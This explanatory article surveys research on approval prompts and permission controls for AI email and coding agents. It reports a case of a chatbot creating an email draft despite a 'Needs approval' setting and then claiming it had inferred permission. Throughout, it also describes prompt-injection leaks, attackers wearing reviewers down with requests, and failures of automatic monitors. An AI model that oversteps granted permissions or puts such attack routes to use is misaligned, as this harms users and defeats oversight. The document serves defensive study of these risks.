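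| Enforcing the rule | The agent complies as best it can | An outside tool checks, a model judges each action, a model writes checking code, or ordinary code checks | The user decides each time |

For example, the owner might write, "Never send invoices to anyone except my accountant." A model could translate her sentence into a rule about recipients and attachments, and ordinary code could then check every send_email call against the rule. She would see no prompts for permitted emails. But if the model mistranslated her sentence, the code would enforce the wrong rule.

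Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities. Twelve systems require little effort from the user, eleven express their policies in a formal language or mathematical structure, and twelve enforce them deterministically, meaning that the same action under the same rule always gets the same result. They also count a user's answer to a prompt as deterministic enforcement. They conclude that no system has all three qualities. The two they consider closest are AC4A, which lacks a concrete formal basis for its policies, and PRUDENTIA, which relies on asking the user frequent questions.

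A system called FORGE appears to be an exception in their own lists. They place it among the systems that accept policies in plain language, those with formally grounded policies and those with deterministic enforcement. FORGE still relies on a model to translate what the user writes, so she may need to check the result, but the gap may be narrower than their conclusion suggests.

Revoking permissions is a clearer weakness. Only six of the 21 systems plainly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those six, including MiniScope, allow it only between sessions. Two others learn from a user's decisions to allow or deny actions but don't let the user reverse what they learned. None of the 21 formally verifies the code that enforces its policies, although that code is a small part of an agent and a mistake there would undermine the rest.

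### Five commercial agents, then and now

The same researchers tested Claude's chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex in late May and early June 2026. They created new accounts, connected a test Gmail account to the chatbots and gave the desktop agents access to a local folder. They repeated tasks under each available setting and checked whether revoking a permission worked. Because the programs are closed-source, the researchers could observe their behaviour but not the rules behind it.

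In the most troubling result, Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected. The browser's log contained a request to the connector marked as needing no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. The log is better evidence than a model's account of its own behaviour, which is weak, and the researchers reproduced the result at least three times in June and July. They informed Anthropic on 2 July.

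A draft stays in the mailbox, so this did no direct harm, but a user who had chosen "Needs approval" had good reason to expect a prompt. The researchers concluded that a language model was sometimes approving actions in her place, and that she could prevent this only by blocking the tool.

Anthropic has since changed its settings. The company now documents an automated check in Auto mode, and users can choose Manual mode or, where available, "Always ask". These options address the complaint if they work as documented. An owner would be wise to test this by requesting a harmless draft and seeing whether the prompt appears, because the earlier fault was a mismatch between a label and what the software did.

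In chat mode, ChatGPT required approval for every action covered by a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. OpenAI now lets users allow low-risk actions or all actions in advance. In agent mode, ChatGPT controlled a remote browser and offered no permission settings for it. It freely took actions there that needed approval in chat mode, such as accessing Gmail.

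OpenAI's current app permissions govern connected apps, so the same prompts may not appear if an agent opens a user's mailbox through a website.

The researchers also found that Claude Cowork kept folder permissions in old sessions. New sessions started without them, but the permissions still applied when a user reopened an old session, and the app had no way to revoke them. Codex had a clearly labelled automatic reviewer, which was off by default. Once turned on, it covered every tool in the session, so a user couldn't use it only for reading and approve outgoing messages herself.

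In one test, ChatGPT was stricter than its settings required. The researchers asked it to send an email that imitated a common injection, and it refused on safety grounds.

### Why reading without approval still matters

Many owners will settle on a rule like ChatGPT's "Allow read actions", which lets the assistant read freely but requires approval before it changes anything. In the invoice case, the assistant would have to ask before following the stranger's emailed instruction to forward the invoices. By then, it has already read the stranger's email and may have opened the invoices without asking. If it has opened them, their contents are in the model's context and could leak through any other available route.

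ShadowLeak, EchoLeak and the Superhuman attack all leaked data through channels that an approval prompt for outgoing email doesn't cover. A second connector can create the same gap. If the owner requires approval for Gmail's send tool but has set a messaging app to "Always allow", the assistant could post the invoices there without asking.

Asking before each read would help if the theft required a read the owner didn't expect. Under "Always ask", she could refuse a search for recent invoices before the assistant had any invoices to leak. As with ShadowLeak, asking would not protect private data in the messages she wanted summarised.

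She would also have to choose "Always ask" for every tool that can reach the same data. Anthropic warns that the setting applies only to the chosen tool, and that Claude may be able to get the same information through another tool or connector without asking. If she applies it to her mail search but not to a shared drive that holds copies of the invoices, the assistant can read them there without asking her.

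The other option is to ask for approval at the points where data could leave the user's accounts. Spark asks for confirmation before each task that involves web browsing, and Google tells users to review the plan because Gemini may share their personal information with the sites it chooses. The user approves the whole task once, before the agent has read any text on those sites.

When people use their own connectors in a shared channel, Anthropic says that Claude asks before it starts using them. The user can later review every result before it posts to the channel, and so can judge the text that other people will see. A similar review for a mailbox assistant would have to cover web addresses, images and searches as well as email, so an ordinary request for a summary might lead to dozens of prompts.

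## How well people judge approval requests

Dozens of approval prompts protect an owner only if she refuses the harmful requests. In recent experiments, people refused anywhere from about one in seven harmful requests to three in four. The experiments differed in what the prompts showed, how many came before the harmful one, and how common harmful requests were.

### A simulated day with 18 actions

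Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people who don't work in software. Yan received 121 complete submissions from US residents and analysed 113 after applying exclusion criteria set in advance. Participants supervised an assistant through a scripted day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were needed for what the user had asked. The other seven overreached, for instance by reading bank transactions, buying a $25 lounge pass or announcing the trip publicly.

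Yan compared three interfaces:

- **Approval of every action:** The participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automatic review:** A language model let eight actions run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached.
- **Standing rules:** The participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

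| | Approval of every action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

Participants who wrote their own rules blocked the least. Their adjusted blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of participants asked to approve each action, and 14.5 points lower than that of participants with automatic review. The second difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead under all three interfaces.

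The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask". Those rules triggered prompts for 199 overreaching actions, and participants approved 133 of them. Only 15 overreaching actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked two overreaching actions and no necessary ones, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

People who reviewed every action individually approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. When "ask" rules sent overreaching actions to participants for review, they approved 66.8%. Yan could not determine why. Some of the most cautious people may have chosen "never", which would leave them out of the second figure. That can't explain the whole gap, because the blocking rates in the table include automatic refusals and are still higher for people who reviewed every action.

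The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the time saved was too small and variable to be reliable once Yan included the time spent writing the rules. Participants reported feeling highly in control with all three interfaces, so an owner's feeling of control is a poor guide to how well she is protected.

Some of the overreaching actions were mild. Of the 34 people asked to approve or block each action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, their blocking rate rises from 59.6% to 67.6%. But 12 of the 34 let the assistant read private messages, and 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

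The simulation put no real money or data at risk, and a session took about 11 minutes, so it can't show what happens after weeks of prompts. The four categories were broad, and narrower rules might have led to fewer "ask" choices. Yan added participants to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, but the gap was similar without them. The assistant overreached on its own, and no attacker tried to make a request look legitimate.

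### Approval rates in deployed agents

Most published approval rates come from coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The Decoder reports that new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give the agent more autonomy.

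A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. Measuring how well people judge requests requires knowing which ones were harmful.

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a coding environment and replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

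Anthropic published the test to justify making its automatic reviewer the default. The testers had no project of their own to protect, which probably made them less careful. The reviewer did worse on real mistakes. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from Anthropic's own use, and the company said then that it was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

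Other research also suggests that scrutiny declines with repetition. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), people reviewing code changes proposed by AI agents had an approval rate 14.5 percentage points higher in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. The changes didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written changes fell over the same period. Reviewers may have learned which agent changes to trust, so the rise doesn't prove that they became careless. But the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing permission details because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

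An owner may not notice that she has stopped checking approval requests. A 12-person study in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people could describe lapses in their oversight afterwards but often didn't recognise them at the time.

### What a better prompt can change

Some harmful requests look harmless when the approval prompt shows only the next action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note contains injected instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the user has to know where the contents came from to recognize the problem.

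The researchers tested four kinds of prompt with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, six of them harmful, involving email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
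| Those details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the last version, the prompt included a quote of the user's restriction and a statement, linked to the relevant events, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. It didn't show whether the action broke her restriction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information improved results by an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this further gain was uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point decline. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either the log or the consequence view. The better prompts also made people refuse slightly more legitimate requests.

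In a real product, software would have to work out an action's consequence before showing it to the owner. In a separate test, the researchers' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations and missed the rest. If the software missed a problem, the owner might still trust the prompt because it was clear.

The three experiments differ in how common harmful requests were:

| Experiment | Harmful requests among those shown | Harmful requests refused |
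|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence view | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Anthropic, coding commands | 1 per session | 13.6% |

The tasks and people differed too, but the frequency of harmful requests probably explains part of the gap. Someone who sees a harmful request every few minutes has reason to keep checking for them. Such requests are rare in an ordinary mailbox, so the higher refusal rates probably overstate how often people would refuse them there.

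### When users stop reviewing

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of AI agents damaging, losing or leaking files, or having flaws that could lead to this. The reports concern files and coding, so the figures don't carry over directly to email. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. For example, a prompt to run a setup script may look routine and reveal nothing about the code inside.

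The 80 reports mostly concern missing review, since a user who has turned prompts off has no requests to judge. Zhong and colleagues say users turn prompts off because sessions would otherwise require hundreds of answers. The collection can't show how often prompts fail, because people rarely publish a report when a prompt works. User review was also one of several causes. The model contributed to 168 reports and the software around it to 218.

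The researchers propose letting an agent work on a staged copy of the files. The user reviews all the changes at the end and decides whether to keep them. The system still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, because a leak can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, their system matched the usual success rate of 99% with fewer interruptions. An email assistant can do something similar by saving its replies as drafts for the owner to review together.

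### Testing designs on simulated users

In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a system for comparing ways to involve users in permission decisions. They tested six permission assistants in three scenarios, using three synthetic responders in place of people. They found that user input could significantly improve privacy and security and that AI help with decisions could reduce mental effort, but no design was best in every context.

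One assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan, the simulations showed that a rule suited to one case might not fit a later one. *Let the Agent Do It?* also cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue. A system that learns from them could turn approvals an owner gave out of fatigue into a standing permission.

Synthetic responders make it easy to test many designs under the same conditions, but they behave as the researchers configured them to. *Janus* can therefore show how a design would perform if users tired in a certain way, but Yan's participants are better evidence of what people do.

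### A rule for when to ask

A prompt prevents a loss only if the action is harmful and the user catches it. It is worth showing if:

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Whether to ask the user for approval depends on four quantities: the chance *q* that the action is harmful, the chance *d* that she catches it if it is, the loss *L* if a harmful action goes ahead, and the loss *c* from interrupting her. The expected loss is *q* × *L* without a prompt and *q* × (1 − *d*) × *L* + *c* with one, so asking is better when *q* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*.

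The figures below are invented:

| Action | *q* | *d* | *L* | Expected loss prevented | *c* | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email | 1 in 2,500 | 60% | $10,000 | $2.40 | $0.25 | Yes |
| Change a label | 1 in 100 | 60% | $1 | $0.006 | $0.25 | No |

The assistant is more likely to choose a wrong label than to send a harmful email, but the owner can correct a label in seconds. The cost *c* should also include the harm from legitimate actions she refuses by mistake.

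The inputs can vary between two uses of the same operation. In the invoice case, a short reply to the supplier has a low *q* and a modest *L*. Both are much higher if the assistant forwards a batch of invoices to an unknown address just after processing a stranger's email. A product that estimated these differences could ask for approval before sending the second email and send the first without asking.

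### When prompts multiply

The table varies *d* while keeping *q*, *L* and the basic cost of the email prompt the same. It uses an invented baseline of 60% and three measured rates from different settings. The consequence view took about twice as long as a short prompt, so its cost is doubled.

| Situation | *d* | Expected loss prevented | *c* | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence view (Hossain and colleagues) | 76% | $3.04 | $0.50 | $2.54 |
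| Baseline (invented) | 60% | $2.40 | $0.25 | $2.15 |
| Early in a session (Anthropic) | 17% | $0.68 | $0.25 | $0.43 |
| After 50 or more prompts (Anthropic) | 5% | $0.20 | $0.25 | −$0.05 |

In the last row, the prompt costs more than it saves. The owner needs another safeguard, such as a block, because sending the email without asking would carry an expected loss of $4. With a much larger *L*, asking would be worthwhile even if she caught only 5% of the harmful emails, but she would still miss the other 95%.

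Unimportant prompts also make the important ones less effective. On a hypothetical day with 10 emails and 90 label changes, the prompts bring a net benefit of $21.50 if the assistant asks only about the emails and *d* stays at 60%. If it asks about all 100 actions and this keeps *d* at 5%, the prompts bring a net loss of about $23.

Turan (2026) modelled the same effect in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 coding-agent actions. The simulated reviewer was perfectly reliable for a fixed number of prompts, after which reliability fell by two percentage points per prompt to a minimum of 20%. When that number was 25, the safest policy referred 64% of actions to the reviewer and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when every action was referred.

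This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it isn't independent evidence that they do. The model's starting catch rate of 100% may also be too high, given that Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in a session.

An attacker could deliberately tire a reviewer with approval requests. In Turan's simulation, one harmful action hidden among 50 harmless ones got through 40% of the time when the system requested approval for most routine actions. It never got through when the system requested approval for only 26% of them, although it did under that policy too once there were enough harmless actions. A stranger could try this on a mailbox by sending many messages that each lead to a trivial approval request.

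### Protection or blame

A prompt can protect the user, but it also records her agreement. A commentary on tianpan.co (2026) argues that if a user has approved every request of a certain kind for two weeks, the log should report that rate instead of "user approved". After Matt Robb complained about Muse, Meta said that in similar cases the agent had asked for permission correctly. If an owner clicks "Allow" on the forwarded invoices after a hundred routine prompts, the company can cite her click if something goes wrong, even though the prompt gave her little protection.

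The argument for keeping approval prompts is that some decisions depend on facts only the user has. Brigham and colleagues describe an email asking for details of a family reunion, where only the user may know whether the sender is a relative. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that people are indispensable for this reason, but accept that current prompts force a choice between effort and security. They found approval prompts in 15 of 21 deployed agent systems. This shows how much companies rely on prompts, but it doesn't show that the prompts work, because companies would have the same reason to include them if their main value were to shift blame.

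Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people will review a whole task when they get the chance. However, they may reject a plan because it is poor work, so these rates don't measure security.

Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough. Yan's automatic review cut them from 18 to 10, but participants approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% when they saw every action. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so fewer prompts could still help over a working day. The evidence for more informative prompts is stronger, since Hossain and colleagues more than halved harmful approvals by showing people what an action would do. Even then, people approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests, which is too many for a prompt to be the only protection against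 a stranger getting an owner's invoices.

A company that treats its users' clicks as informed consent should find out how many dangerous requests those users catch. It could repeat Anthropic's test, which doesn't run anything dangerous, using email prompts and volunteers who use the product every day.

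## Making an approval cover only the action shown

Reading an approval prompt carefully protects the account owner only if the email sent is the one she read. A model misled by a stranger's message may also write the prompt, and the details of the tool call may change after she approves it. Even if the call doesn't change, it may have effects that the prompt left out.

Deployed products have had these faults. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval never covered the action that ran. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after the facts it was based on had changed.

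The remedy is effect binding, which makes an approval valid only for the exact action, arguments and content that the user saw.

### From a proposed email to a one-time approval

Effect binding needs a trusted program that the model can send requests to but can't alter. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built one called ASU. Suppose the owner has asked her assistant to answer the supplier and attach a delivery schedule. With ASU, the email would go through these steps:

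1. The model proposes a send_email call with a recipient, a body and an attachment. ASU's gateway, a program on a separate computer, holds the call.
2. The gateway puts the call into a standard form, so that trivial differences such as capital letters in an address disappear. It refuses any argument it doesn't recognise.
3. It computes a digest of the result, a short string that works like a fingerprint. A change to the input gives a different digest.
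4. It builds the approval prompt from the held call and shows it on the owner's phone. Any explanation from the model appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
5. If she approves, her phone signs the digest together with an identifier for this approval and a random number used only once.
6. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and sends the email it has been holding. If the model resubmits the call with different arguments, the digests don't match and nothing runs.

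The owner approves the digest *h* = *H*(*D*), where *D* is the call in its standard form and *H* is the digest function. A later call *D′* can run only if *H*(*D′*) = *h* and the approval is unused and unexpired.

| What happens after she approves | Does the approval still hold? |
|---|---|
| The recipient changes to the stranger's address | No |
| The call gains a blind copy to someone else | No |
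| One word of the body changes | No |
| The attachment changes to a different file | No |
| The file keeps its name but its contents change | No, provided the digest covers the contents |
| The supplier's address appears in capital letters | Yes |
| The assistant tries to send the same email twice | Only for the first one |
| The approval expires before the email goes out | No |

A call may identify an attachment only by its file name. If someone replaced the delivery schedule with the firm's invoices under the same name, a digest of the name would still match. The gateway should therefore include the file's contents in the digest, or save its own copy of the file when it shows the prompt.

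*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares approving a tool with approving an exact call, using a proof assistant, software that checks each step of a proof. Suppose a user, Alice, approves a reply. If her approval permits whichever email is sent next, an injected call can run first and send her private data. That call uses up the approval, so the system blocks her reply. If the approval covers the exact arguments, an injected call can run only if it sends the reply she approved. A leak remains, though it is very small for most mailboxes. An attacker who can observe when her emails are sent may learn whether the private data is identical to the approved reply, because a matching call would send it one step early.

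### Consent integrity

Banks faced a similar problem with online payments. The chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* requires payment providers to tell the payer the amount and the payee. The code that authorises the payment must be specific to that amount and payee.

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, applies this idea to AI agents under the name consent integrity. It has four conditions:

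- A trusted program describes the action from the action itself, never from the agent's account of it.
- The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go.
- The prompt and the answer travel over a channel that the agent can't write to or answer on.
- No other action can run under the approval.

Weng's prototype analyses and describes actions, and ties each approval to one of them. It assumes that the protected channel is in place and that the agent can't act without going through the check.

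The condition about security facts is the hardest to meet. Weng worked on coding agents, whose commands can hide what they do, so the prototype asks the user about anything it can't interpret. It let through 10.0% of 1,330 known ways to misuse ordinary programs, and it marked 87.0% of 28,798 normal commands as impossible to inspect. Trusting more programs would reduce the share of normal commands marked this way but let through more misuse. An email call is easier to describe because its recipient, body and attachments are already separate fields.

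An assistant that operates webmail through a browser doesn't produce such a structured call. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a browser that inspects the form the agent is about to submit and describes it in a panel that the web page can't alter. In 24 scenarios, attacks succeeded 68–100% of the time without the card, depending on the model, and never with it. The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks. However, the researchers simulated the approver. The browser's final check covers details such as the recipient and the amount, but for email it would also have to cover the body and attachments.

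### Nine approval designs compared

Kodathala and colleagues ran ASU and eight alternatives on the same gateway, so that the designs differed only in how they handled approval.

| Design | What the user approves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | Nothing | Everything the policy allows |
| Chat confirmation | A question in the agent's own chat | The agent can write both the question and the answer |
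| Narrated card | The agent's description of a call, on a separate device | The description may be false |
| Unbound approval | A whole run or session | The agent can use it for actions she never saw |
| One-time code | A code that doesn't name the action | The agent can use the code for a different call |
| Payment-style signing | The payee and amount | Other details stay hidden |
| Confirmation on the agent's computer | A trusted card, without a second device or signature | An attacker who controls the computer can interfere |
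| ASU | A trusted card with the agent's explanation in a marked box | The user may believe the explanation |
| ASU without the explanation | The trusted card alone | The user may still approve a harmful action |

Some of the scripted attacks began only after the user approved something. They changed the arguments, reused an old approval, stretched a standing approval to a new recipient, or redirected a file name to another file. All of them worked every time against unbound approval, and none worked against ASU. The researchers expected this, since an approval that names one action can't authorise another.

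Binding doesn't help if the user approves a false description. To test this, the researchers replayed 609 pairs from AgentDojo, each made up of a user task and an injected task. The agent claimed to be carrying out the user's request while it submitted the attacker's. When a simulated approver compared the prompt with the task, attacks succeeded 54% of the time with a narrated card and 3% with ASU. The attacks that succeeded with ASU used actions that the policy allowed without asking, such as fetching a web page.

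That approver never overlooks a difference, so 3% is a best case. Another simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. With this second approver, ASU's rate was 54%, no better than the narrated card's, but it fell to 5% when the explanation was removed. Showing the model's reassuring summary beside an accurate prompt could therefore undo much of the prompt's benefit.

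Hiding details also let more attacks through. With an honest description and a simulated approver that sometimes missed things, 20% of attacks got through with payment-style signing, compared with 6% with the full card. A payee and an amount are a poor summary of an email, because the danger may be in the body or a second recipient.

A trusted card on the agent's own computer did as well as the separate phone in every AgentDojo test, but the researchers never simulated an attacker who controlled that computer's screen. The phone would matter in that case, and its signature also gives the owner a record that other people can verify.

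### Language models as approvers

The researchers also asked 15 language models from nine companies to judge 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. In one attack, the user asked the agent to send a report to her boss, and the agent added a blind copy to an outsider. All 15 models approved the request when they had only the agent's description, but refused it when they had the trusted card, which listed both recipients.

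Overall, the models caught 30% of attacks when they judged from the agent's description and 98% when they judged from the card. With the card, they also refused 16% of the harmless requests, compared with none when they used the description. Of those 103 refusals, 88 cited the placeholder text that the researchers had used instead of real messages. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%.

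These results are relevant to products that use an automatic reviewer, but Kodathala and colleagues did not test people. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw an action's exact details still approved 43.3% of harmful requests. The tasks were different, but this result is a good reason not to expect 98% from a mailbox owner.

### The formal proof and the audit

Kodathala and colleagues checked ASU's protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a model of a security protocol and can prove that none exist. Their model assumed a fully hostile agent that could open any number of sessions. Tamarin proved that, in this model, an action could run only if the user had approved it, and that each approval worked at most once. All 53 statements they tested gave the expected result, including those meant to fail for weaker designs.

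The proof that the user approved the action rests on three assumptions:

- She decides from the trusted part of the prompt and not from the agent's explanation.
- Only she can register the device that approves her actions.
- The page that displays the prompt is honest about what her device will sign.

When the researchers removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. The first assumption is about human behaviour, so no proof about the protocol can establish it.

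The same team audited ten toolkits that developers use to build agents. Of the eight approval mechanisms in which they could measure binding, three bound the action fully, one bound it partly, and four allowed it to change after approval. Five mechanisms would run an approved action twice if someone restored the agent to an earlier state. The audit did not cover the mailbox prompts in ChatGPT or Claude. An owner can see what those prompts display, but not whether the email sent has to match.

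### When the same call has a different effect

Suppose the owner approves an email to her firm's accounts list, and someone adds an outsider to the list before the email goes out. The call is unchanged and its digest still matches, but the email reaches someone she never considered. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* describes this as stale consent. In its tests on 1,377 calls proposed by language models, ordinary forms of approval allowed an unsafe, broader effect in 7.8% of cases. The rate depended heavily on how the tools worked, and was higher when calls referred to things that could change, such as a list.

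The paper's own system, EffectGuard, first works out what the call would do without running it. For the accounts list, that would mean showing the owner the actual recipients. EffectGuard checks the effect again just before the call runs. In the tests, it allowed no unsafe effects and blocked no harmless calls whose effects had stayed within the approval.

An approval check covers only the facts its designers included. The system in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) ties each single-use approval to one exact action and checks the current state before the action takes effect. It preserved all 700 harmless cases in an outside test, but permitted invalid effects in 25% of the attack suite because those attacks broke rules the check did not include.

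Another approach is to check the changes an action made against the approval before the agent continues, as EffectMatch does in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026). EffectMatch rejected the mismatches in all 39 combinations of task and fault. This approach suits changes to mail rules or shared folders better than emails, which nobody can retrieve once they have reached a stranger.

The model is a poor safeguard against outdated approvals. Santos-Grueiro told five models the rule on authorisation, then changed the facts while they were working. When they weren't told of the change, all five usually went ahead, even when they could have found out by checking. He proposes that the service carrying out the action check the approval and use it up in a single step, at the time of the action.

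### Showing what earlier steps add up to

Binding would not have stopped the report.csv leak that Hossain and colleagues describe, in which the file for the auditor held raw invoice rows instead of summary totals. The prompt showed the same recipient and file as the call, so their digest would have matched.

Their system, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, keeps a record of where each file came from. If the agent writes a new file *z′* after using the sources *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the file inherits all their origins:

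*L*(*z′*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

Here *L* is the set of origins attached to a file. The rule applies even if the agent copied nothing from a source, so report.csv stays linked to the raw rows. Before the agent sends the file, a monitor compares these origins with the user's restriction. It classifies the action as allowed, as a violation, or, if the record is incomplete, as unknown. The same record supplies the consequence statement in the approval prompt.

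The monitor can also block an action without asking anyone. In tests with two small open models, blocking violations and unknown cases reduced runs with unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model, and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. Without the links between files, the monitor detected 60.0% of violations that built up over several steps, down from 86.2%.

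This protection depends on a complete record. When part of the record was missing, the agents completed only 76.7% of legitimate runs, because the monitor blocked many unknown cases. An owner whose invoices pass from a shared drive into an email would need a record that covers both connectors.

### A harmful email, accurately shown

In the invoice case, a perfect prompt would name the stranger's address and list the recent invoices as attachments. If the owner clicks "Allow", effect binding ensures that exactly this email goes out. It can't correct her decision, cover actions that never trigger a prompt, or solve approval fatigue. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, an agent that kept asking still got a harmful action approved 45–60% of the time, even with limits on the number of requests.

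In *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?* (Haupert and Gabert, 2019), 100 online banking customers paid two invoices using the confirmation method they used at home. During the second payment, the researchers secretly replaced the payee's account number and displayed the false details on the confirmation page. Many participants checked the payment against that page instead of the original invoice, and a majority didn't check it at all.

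A mailbox owner could make the same mistake if the assistant's summary gave the stranger's address as the supplier's. The approval prompt would accurately show the address in the call, which would match the summary. To find the error, she would have to check that address against one she already had, such as the one on an old invoice from the supplier.

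## Requiring a reason for each action

An accurate approval prompt can show the owner that an email would send her invoices to an unfamiliar address, but she still has to work out whether the email has anything to do with her request. Some systems help by requiring a justification, a stated reason or purpose for an action, and checking it before the action runs. In the invoice case, she asked for a summary and one reply, and forwarding the invoices doesn't help with either.

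### From database queries to tool calls

The idea comes from databases. Under purpose-based access control, a database stores the permitted purposes alongside the data, and every query must state its purpose. For example, if a shop holds a customer's address for deliveries, an employee can look it up to send a parcel, but the database returns nothing if the same employee states the purpose as marketing.

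Requiring a reason works only if people state their purposes honestly. An employer can limit the purposes that each job allows and discipline anyone who lies. It is harder to ensure that a language model's stated purpose is accurate when the model has just processed a stranger's email. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) compare several kinds of access control and note that purpose-based control relies on a declared purpose and only partly checks what a tool call would do.

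For AI assistants, "justification" can mean three different things:

| Justification | What produces it | What it is based on | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reason written by the model | The model that proposes the action | Everything in its context, including the stranger's email | "The auditor is waiting for these invoices" |
| A purpose derived from the request | A separate program or model | The owner's request alone | Summarise unread mail and send one reply to the supplier |
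| A judgment that the action serves the request | A second model, just before the action runs | The request and the proposed call, and in some products the emails too | Forwarding the invoices doesn't serve the request |

### Why the model's own reason can't authorize anything

A model's explanation may not match what caused its action. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) cites studies in which models' stated reasoning left out factors that had influenced their answers. For example, an assistant that forwards invoices because of a stranger's email might explain that the supplier needs them.

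The attacker can also supply the reason. If the attacker writes that an auditor is waiting for the invoices, the model may repeat this when the software requires a justification.

Zhu and Wang tested a rule that accepted any written reason for an action. It allowed 62.5% of 96 actions that contradicted the user's request or other known facts. A separate rule that sent every use of a high-risk tool for review stopped the rest, so requiring a reason added no protection.

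### Turning a reason into claims that software can check

Explanation-bound execution makes the model break its reason into specific claims. A gateway like ASU's compares these with facts that it holds independently.

| Claim | What the gateway compares it with | If they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The operations that the user's request permits | Deny |
| Effect, such as the number of records | The call itself and the limits of the request | Deny |
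| Destination | The call itself and the request | Deny |
| Risk | The gateway's own rating of the tool | Review, if the model understated the risk |
| Outside content in the context | The gateway's record of that content | Deny, if the model left it out |

The check allows the action if every claim matches and the tool isn't high-risk. It sends the action for review if a fact is missing or the model reports high uncertainty. Low reported uncertainty doesn't count in the action's favor, and the gateway ignores any free-text summary.

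The gateway also applies the account's ordinary permissions and any separate controls on effects. It follows the strictest of the three decisions, so it blocks a forbidden action even if the explanation is perfect. An action sent for review becomes a draft. If someone approves the draft, the gateway is supposed to check all the facts again before running it. Zhu and Wang tested only the creation of drafts, not this later step.

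For quantities, the rule is:

*b*(*x*) ≤ *b*(*e*) ≤ *b*(*C*)

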